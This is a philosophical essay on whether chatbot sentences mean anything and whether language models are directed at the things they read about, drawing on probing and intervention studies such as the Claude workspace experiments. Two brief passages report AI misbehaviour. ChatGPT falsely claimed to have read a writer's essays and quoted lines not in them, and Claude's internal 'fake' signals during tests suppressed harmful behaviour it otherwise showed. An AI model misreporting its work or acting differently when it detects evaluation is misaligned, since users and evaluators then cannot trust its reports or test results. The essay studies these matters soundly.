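Most people would grant Grice's view that intentions settle what a speaker means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the more surprising claim that literal meaning needs intentions too. In their example, a woman called Sita thinks she sees the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can tell. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the sports equipment, and on that reading what she said is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would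 judge it false. If that judgement is right, her intention decided what "bat" meant, even though all the evidence available to her listeners favoured the other meaning.

Their other main example is "There is something in the boot." A boot is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. They argue that Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking, but her intention isn't enough by itself. If she is in Toronto among Canadians, she can't use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to think they will recognise what she means.

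They then generalise from these cases. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words with one set of conventions, and they say that the speaker's attitudes do this. A child who has never heard of a convention can still have these attitudes, because the attitudes needn't be conscious thoughts about language. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the sports equipment. If a belief involving the animal concept leads her to speak, that is enough for an implicit intention.

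Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions:

- Before a model processes a text, another program cuts it into chunks called tokens, which are often shorter than a word and needn't correspond to units of meaning.
- Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
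- The same kind of program can be trained on brain scans or the structure of proteins, and nothing in the vectors tells it which kind of data it has.
- Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.
- It picks each token partly at random, and can give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

When Sita tells someone how to get to New York University by subway, by contrast, she remembers the route and puts it into words.

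The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that the model starts with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems gave "bank" one vector for both its river and finance senses. Current models repeatedly replace a word's vector with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. The same spelling can therefore lead to different internal states, which a model would need to tell the two bats apart. The point about training is also weaker than it looks, because what people write depends partly on what their words mean, so a program may have to pick up something about meaning to predict text well. Finding out whether models do so requires evidence from inside them.

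### Learning from meaningless answers

Nora can learn from the chatbot that foxes climb fences, which seems hard to explain if its answer means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers give the answer an "ersatz" meaning. They compare this with finding an ant's trail in the sand that happens to have the shape of an English sentence. We can't help reading it, and in effect we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it.

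In their example, someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading makes the answer relevant and is more likely to teach her something. No fact about the answer makes this reading correct. They accept that a reader who took the answer to be about sports equipment wouldn't, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it. She would only have chosen a reading that was unlikely to teach her anything.

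This explains how we can learn from the output. But surely the reader who thinks of sports equipment has misunderstood the answer, just as she would have if it were in an encyclopedia. She hasn't merely missed a chance to learn something. This is a strong reason to look for an account on which the answer has its own meaning.

### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) offer such an account in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Suppose Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The claim is false, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but his word "Peano"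 still refers to Peano, because people have been passing the name on since Peano's time. If some ants happened to form the same sentence, it wouldn't be about anyone.

Luke has no more experience of Peano than a chatbot or the ants do, yet his words refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think that lack of experience can't be what prevents the ants' words from referring. A language model learns from words that already have a history of referring to things, and that history may be enough to make its own words refer. They don't claim to have proved this, and they leave open whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words and whether it has the minimal intention to use them as others do, which may also be required.

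Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him. But they argue that he has to defer to earlier speakers, and that this requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person doesn't intend to use the name as others have, so their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita was talking about.

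The aardvark example isn't enough to support the argument. It shows that someone can give an old name a new use on purpose, but not that people need a further intention each time they go on using a name in the old way. The point about bats is better, because the history of the word "bat" supplies both meanings and can't settle which one is meant.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already proposed a purely causal account in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. On their view, a name an AI system uses can refer to the main source of the information the system received in training in connection with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text that uses the name was about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a bank's chatbot would refer to Ali whenever it told some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to relying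 on training alone. The natural repair is to count the current conversation too, since the name in the chatbot's message came from the customer's record.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that the contents of AI systems, and whatever gives them those contents, could be very different from those of humans. If so, conditions drawn from human speakers might not apply to a language model. But it would also be unclear whether the model's state had the same object as Nora's thought when she read its reply.

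### Words with a history

Grindrod thinks much of the debate has started in the wrong place, because philosophers have asked whether language models meet the conditions for having contentful mental states. He doubts that learning to predict text is enough for that. But a theory of how thoughts come to be about things needn't also be the right theory of language. He also draws on the philosopher Emma Borg's point that even if people's intentions were needed to set up a convention, it wouldn't follow that everyone who later uses the convention needs the same intentions.

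Millikan's theory is useful here because it relies on a word's history rather than on what a speaker intends. On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, the chatbot's "fox" belongs to the same line of copies as ours if that history helps explain why the word appears in its reply. He argues that it does, because the model learned from an enormous record of people using the word to tell one another about foxes. An ant's trail has no such connection to the word's history. He thinks the same is true of the output of a simple program that only looks up which word most often follows the last one, because its statistics are too shallow to reflect why people chose their words.

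He also applies an account by the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who deal directly with a thing, and add to what the community knows about it, from people who only use its name. Anyone who talks about Aristotle today belongs to the second group. On this account, language models always belong to it too, so their words can refer to things only because other people have dealt with those things directly.

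Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't discuss this use of Millikan, but they answer a similar proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve meaning in a comparable way because they are sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask us to imagine a community whose language looks like English but means something completely different. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would produce the same sentences. They conclude that models respond to the patterns and not to whether the text is intelligible.

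This test is unfair, since patterns in text are the only route by which meaning could affect a model trained on text. It is like testing whether a smoke alarm is sensitive to fire while keeping the amount of smoke the same. An externalist can also accept that the two models would produce the same sentences, because those sentences could still have different objects, just as "Rusty is back" was about one animal when Nora's brother said it and about another when his counterpart on a distant planet did.

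Grindrod admits that ambiguous words remain an open problem for his account. He mentions a proposal that what people say afterwards can settle what an earlier word referred to, and suggests that a speaker's intention may be only one of several things that can give a word its meaning.

### Can a word be settled without an intention?

Stone and Stojnić address the problem of ambiguity in a reply from June 2026, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They deny that intentions fix the literal meaning even of what people say. In one of their examples, a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her answer is false and she loses the point, even though she never intended to use that word. In another, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the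 nurse tests a patient at four, it would be odd to say that the message meant nothing.

On their account, which word someone has used depends on which item the brain's language system selected, and that item is connected through earlier speakers to the word's origin. "Racket" for noise and "racket" for tennis have different origins, so they are different words. The account also gives the right result for Sita, who said something false because she had selected the word for the animal. We therefore don't need her intention to explain the case, and selection gives the better answer in slips of the tongue, where a speaker selects a word she didn't intend.

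One argument is that language models also select words. In training, a model's vectors for "racket" in passages with "tennis" and "serve" move away from its vectors for "racket" in passages with "din" and "banging". On this view, once the model has selected a word, the word has its ordinary meaning. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

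Pronouns are harder, because "she" can stand for anyone female. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language settle these cases too, and cite this sentence as evidence: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make better sense. Stone and Stojnić explain this by a rule that links "her" to the person in the matching position earlier in the sentence. A few examples like this don't show that rules can settle what every pronoun refers to, and Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that most theorists still appeal to intentions.

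If they are wrong about pronouns, some of a chatbot's sentences may lack a definite object. But "A fox can climb a two-metre fence" contains no pronouns, and nothing in Nora's conversation suggests an unusual sense of "fox". Even if a chatbot produced "There is something in the boot" with no context to settle which kind of boot it was, the sentence would have two possible meanings rather than none.

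Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on whether a convention can apply to a sentence when its producer wasn't trying to follow that convention. Slips of the tongue show that it can. A defender could reply that the contestant was at least trying to speak English, but that general aim can't explain why her answer was about rats, because she wasn't trying to say "rats". The language she was speaking and the word she selected explain it, and both may be present when a chatbot writes a sentence.

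The other half of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is also weaker than it looks. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an inner representation and what someone says, which is close to what Stone and Stojnić call selecting a word. If researchers found suitable representations in language models, the models might have implicit intentions by this standard.

### Three claims about the fox sentence

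People who ask whether the chatbot's reply is about foxes may have any of three claims in mind:

- The sentence is about foxes in English.
- Nora intends foxes, in Brentano's sense, when she reads it.
- The model intended foxes when it produced the sentence.

The claim about Nora is the least controversial. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on it, because a reader can't give a sentence an ersatz meaning without thinking of something. But Nora's thought doesn't establish either of the other claims, since the ants' trail could also make her think of foxes.

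The claim about the sentence also seems true. On the indirect reading of Brentano's later view, the sentence's object is whatever someone who understood it would think of. With the brother's note behind the fridge, we could also point to what the writer was thinking, but with the chatbot we may have only the reader. If the language, rather than the reader's whim, determines what counts as understanding the sentence, then the reader is enough, and the sentence is about foxes even if nobody reads it.

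It doesn't follow that the model intended foxes. A chatbot could produce a true English sentence about them without being directed at anything, as Searle could hand out a correct answer in Chinese. Failing to separate these claims makes the dispute look simpler than it is:

| | Is the sentence about foxes? | Did the model intend foxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, though readers treat it as if it were | No |
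| Mandelkern and Linzen | Plausibly, through the history of the word | Left open |
| Grindrod | Yes, for the same reason | Probably not, if it has only learned to predict text |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes, because the model selected an English word | The sentence's meaning doesn't require it |
| Keshet | Only in a derived way | No |
| Cappelen and Dever, in 2025 | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the view Cappelen and Dever call "whole hog", on which ChatGPT believes, wants and asserts things much as people do. They rely on how naturally people attribute such states to it and how well those attributions work. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be. They also think a chatbot's words can be meaningful and still misleading about the chatbot itself. In 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her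 essays, then quoted lines that weren't in them. Its claim to be reading was false, and we can say so only if we take the words in their ordinary sense.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss a related argument by Cappelen and Dever. The argument is that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's remarks into questions, but lasts with current chatbots. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation could equally well strengthen the illusion. They also note that a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already describes the program as a speaker. Someone who says this may mean only that the words appeared on the screen, but the verb makes it easy to slip into making a claim about a mind.

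## Can a language model be directed at what it reads about?

Suppose Nora types to the chatbot, "There is a fox in the yard. Should I shut the hens in?" Now the model is the hearer. Its reply may be about foxes because English words get their meaning from how people have used them, but that could be true whether or not anything inside the model stands for the fox while it reads her message.

The vectors for her message pass through layers that each revise them, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the numbers at each stage the model's activations. If the model is directed at the fox, some of these activations presumably stand for the fox.

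### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters using others, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought that AI programs that manipulate symbols had the same difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises it again for language models. A vector computed from text for the word "fox" seems no better connected to foxes than a dictionary entry is.

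They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with what it stands for, such as "fox" with foxes.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with representations of sights, sounds and movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects it with other words, such as "vixen" and "animal".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
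- **Epistemic grounding** connects it with a store of facts.

Only referential grounding lets someone learning from a dictionary connect its words to things rather than just to other words. Connecting "fox" with a picture of a fox isn't enough, because we still have to explain what makes the picture about foxes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

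One possible solution is that a model's vectors are arranged like the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several studies that found such arrangements. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues recovered the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors with better than chance accuracy, and larger models did better. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and it gave good codes for other colours.

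But a matching arrangement isn't enough, because it is too easy to find one. The distances among five vectors might match both the distances among five villages and the age differences among five of Nora's hens. Anders Søgaard has proposed matching a language model's word vectors with an image model's vectors for objects. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) disputes this. Søgaard's proposal leaves open what the image model's vectors are about.

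Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to causes and functions, as Dretske and Millikan did. Foxes affect people, people write about foxes, and their writing shapes the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Nora's message also connects the model with one particular fox. The fox caused her brother to speak, his words caused her to type, and her message changed the model's activations. Nora hasn't seen the fox either, so her own thought depends on a chain only a little shorter.

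A causal chain doesn't explain how a state can be wrong, so the model's states also need a function. Predicting the next token gives them a function that concerns only text. But the raters who guide a chatbot's later training are supposed to prefer true answers. In a 2026 blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states survive this training because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. Those states then have the function of carrying that information, and the model misrepresents the world when they fail to do so.

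The weak point is that this training rewards what raters believe. If most raters wrongly think that foxes can't climb, the training will favour states that match that opinion, and it is hard to see why those states should be about foxes rather than about what people say of them. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raised the same difficulty. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Then the reward depends on whether the code works rather than on anyone's opinion of it, but the functions this gives the model's states concern code, not the fox Nora asked about.

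Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, points out that people also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has grounded states, because they don't claim that grounding is enough for a mind or for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding is worth in that case. It would still be worth something, because Nora's thought has to be about a fox for her to understand her brother, whatever else she needs.

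### Reading a state and changing it

Experiments can partly settle whether a model has suitable states. One method is to train a probe, a second and usually much simpler program, to guess some fact from the model's activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers fit the probe on one set of examples, such as activations labelled "fox" or "no fox", and test it on another. If it does well, the activations carry information about the label.

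A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A detective might work out from the mud on Nora's boots where she has been, but she didn't use the mud to find her way. Buridan made a similar point when he said that the air carries a wall's colour without seeing it. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's answers change as they should if those activations stood for the thing in question.

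In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something:

- it carries information about that thing;
- the model uses this information to perform its task;
- the pattern can misrepresent the thing.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two conditions but drops the third. It argues that neither representing something nor misrepresenting it explains, by itself, why a system succeeds or fails, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. That may be reasonable for engineers, but the third condition is worth keeping here. Nora can mistake a cat for a fox, and a state that could never be wrong wouldn't be directed at a fox in the way her thought is.

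Even all three conditions together don't connect a model's states with actual foxes. Whether a model reads a sentence correctly doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. If Nora passes on her brother's joke, the model may represent the content of her message perfectly even though the yard is empty. An experiment that compares activations with texts shows at most that the model keeps track of texts. The connection to foxes also requires a causal history and a function like those Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

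### From Othello to Claude

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, published in 2021, treated a language model much as we have been treating Nora. It used probes to test whether a model that has read a short text registers the situation described, for example that a chest is now empty. The probes classified statements about the situation as true, false or left open. They recovered many of these facts, and altering the activations changed how the model continued the text. This is evidence that the model carried information about the situation and used it, but the situations were fictional, so there was no actual chest for the model to refer to.

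In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white discs. When they changed the activations to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. It was then misrepresenting the game so far, so all three of Harding's conditions seem to hold.

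*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this model as a case study and argues that if representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think training on prediction alone is most likely to be enough in the case of board games. But the moves determine the position, and most of these games were generated by a computer choosing legal moves at random, with no real board. The position the model kept track of was therefore a feature of its input, even though the input didn't state it.

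In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of real places and people, and trained simple probes to estimate from the models' activations where the places were and when the people had lived. The probes worked well. A name doesn't usually reveal a latitude, so the models must have learned this information in training. Most of the evidence came from probes, however, so it shows much more clearly that the models had the information than that they used it.

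In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave better evidence of use. They asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and they found activations for Texas, which the question doesn't mention. When they replaced these with activations for California, it answered "Sacramento". The altered activations misrepresented where Dallas is, and the answer was wrong in the way we would expect from that mistake. The experiment also comes closer to showing reference, because Dallas and Texas are real and the model was trained on text about them. But it doesn't by itself show why the activations are about Texas rather than about how people use the word "Texas".

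### Words that Claude is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent work, and it introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out what the model is ready to talk about and not just what it is about to say. It turns the activations at a given moment into a ranked list of words.

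In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list. When they swapped the activation for soccer with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, Claude said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, including countries and animals, this kind of swap put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

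The lens looks for activations that lead to words, so that result might seem unsurprising. They therefore also recorded Claude's activations as it was about to talk about various concepts, and split each recording into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder succeeded in 5 per cent, which fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

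Claude can keep something in this part of its activations while doing another task. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the lens, although neither word was in the sentence. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling it to ignore a concept worked only partly, as the concept still appeared more often than when it was given no instruction.

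In another experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When it only had to continue the passage, it supplied "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it had to name the part of speech that would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three points in the same passage. Claude used the grammatical fact both times, but the fact became available for report only when the question required it. Similarly, Block's speakers say "finger" and "singer" correctly without being able to state the rule.

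These experiments give strong evidence of information and use, but weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because someone who thinks of rugby instead of soccer hasn't made a mistake. They don't test reference, because the swaps would presumably have worked just as well if soccer were an imaginary sport that people had written about in great detail.

The method is also limited because the lens in its basic form reads only single tokens, so it could find "fox" much more easily than "the thin fox with the torn ear". More generally, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers often assume, perhaps wrongly, that a concept has one direction in the activations that stays the same across contexts. The work was also not fully independent, since Anthropic was studying its own model. Anthropic did invite outside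 comments, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

### Does the model believe there is a fox?

If "fox" appears in the lens while Claude reads Nora's message, we still don't know whether Claude judges that there is a fox. The word might also have appeared if she had written "There is no fox in the yard" or "Is there a fox in the yard?" In Brentano's terms, we would have evidence of something like a presentation, but not of a judgement.

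The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025). He argued that researchers should look for a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a fox is in the yard or wanting the hens to be safe, and not just for the concepts it uses. His ideal is a "thought log", a running record of all the relevant attitudes. Chalmers assessed probes and several other methods, including reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but none yet provides such a log. He also turned to philosophical theories of content, because activations don't come labeled with the propositions they stand for.

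Some results from the workspace study suggest that Claude has attitudes. The lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when Claude was in a test, and removing these activations could lead to harmful behaviour that Claude otherwise didn't display. The activations therefore played part of the role of disbelief. But the word "fake" alone doesn't show what Claude was treating as fake or how sure it was.

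A better test would be to change one of the model's internal states and see whether many different answers change with it. If a state amounts to believing that a fox is in the yard, altering it should affect what the model says about the hens, the tracks in the mud and whether to leave scraps outside. A state that affects only whether the model uses the word "fox" shouldn't be called a belief.

### Pictures, bodies and a camera in the yard

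Sensory data may not be enough to connect a model's words to the things they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect "fox" with sights, sounds and movements, but it would only be predicting recordings. It would have much richer information than a model that learns from text, but its contact with foxes would still depend on other people's experience. Similarly, a model that takes in photographs may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training gives its states the right function.

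Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically help either. If the model only sends commands to the robot's separate control system, the robot's movements don't give the model's own states new objects. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are better candidates, because they learn from images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that training then preserves at least some states because they help the robot bring about the right result. If such a robot learned to shut the hens in when a fox came, the state that guided it would have a function much like the ones Millikan describes.

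Tools give a chatbot a way to check what it reads. Suppose Nora connects the chatbot to a camera in the yard. It reads her message about the fox, looks at the picture, finds only a cat and tells her so. This resembles the failed fulfilment that Husserl described, when what someone sees conflicts with what she had in mind. The camera lets the chatbot correct a mistake about this yard, which it couldn't do by reading alone. But it is then unclear whether the state about the fox belongs to the model or to the whole system of model, camera and stored notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this open.

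They also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts. A state we label "fox" might cover foxes and whatever else tends to threaten hens in stories. A probe for foxes could work well with such a state, and so could many interventions. Researchers would also have to test the state with badgers and wolves to find the difference.

### Dropping "original" and "derived"

So far we have distinguished directedness that a model has in its own right from directedness that it gets from people. Keshet, for example, compares models to a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

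In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) rejects the distinction. On Choi's definition, a system knows a subject if one finite mechanism can give correct answers to an unlimited range of questions about it. A short program that can multiply numbers of any length knows multiplication, but a printed multiplication table doesn't, because it needs more pages to cover larger numbers. Choi measures this by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of its full description. For a system that knows its subject, this ratio grows without limit as the subject gets larger.

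Choi then identifies intentionality with having such a mechanism. People can detect the mechanism from a system's answers, but it exists whether or not anyone detects it, and it may be in a brain or a computer. On this view, intentionality does not divide into an original kind for brains and a derived kind for machines. Choi thinks current language models have such a mechanism.

This proposal is clear, but it doesn't explain what a state is about. The rule for addition is the same whether someone is counting hens or foxes, so having the rule can't settle which she is counting. Choi says meaning depends on the mechanism together with a specified subject, which determines what counts as a correct answer. But then something has to specify the subject. If the people who ask the questions specify it, the system gets its object from them, and the distinction between original and derived intentionality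 returns. If the system's history specifies it, the explanation depends on how the mechanism arose, which Choi leaves for later work.

### What each theory says about a current model

The same experiments support different conclusions depending on what someone thinks directedness is. In the table, a chatbot has just read Nora's message about the fox.

| Account | Is anything in the model directed at the fox? | On what evidence? |
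|---|---|---|
| Functional (Millikan, Neander, Shea) | Possibly. Some states are about foxes if training kept them because they carried information about foxes. If it kept them because they fitted texts or pleased raters, they may be about those instead | Interventions show that models use such states. The claim about why training kept them rests mostly on argument |
| Signalling (Skyrms, Shea and colleagues) | Yes, in a weak sense, if later layers respond to a state that makes a fox more probable. But the bell has content in this sense even when only a motor responds to it | Probes for what a state indicates, and swaps for how the rest of the model responds |
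| Phenomenal (Horgan and Tienson, Kriegel) | Not in its own right, unless the model has conscious experiences | None of these experiments settles it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences |
| Interpretive, by prediction (Dennett) | Yes, to the extent that we can predict its answers by assuming it believes there is a fox | Its answers to many different questions. Internal states matter only if they improve the predictions |
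| Interpretive, by responsibility (Brandom) | Only if it can take on commitments and answer for them. Keshet argues that it can't | Whether it gives reasons and withdraws mistaken claims, and whether people are right to treat these as its own commitments |
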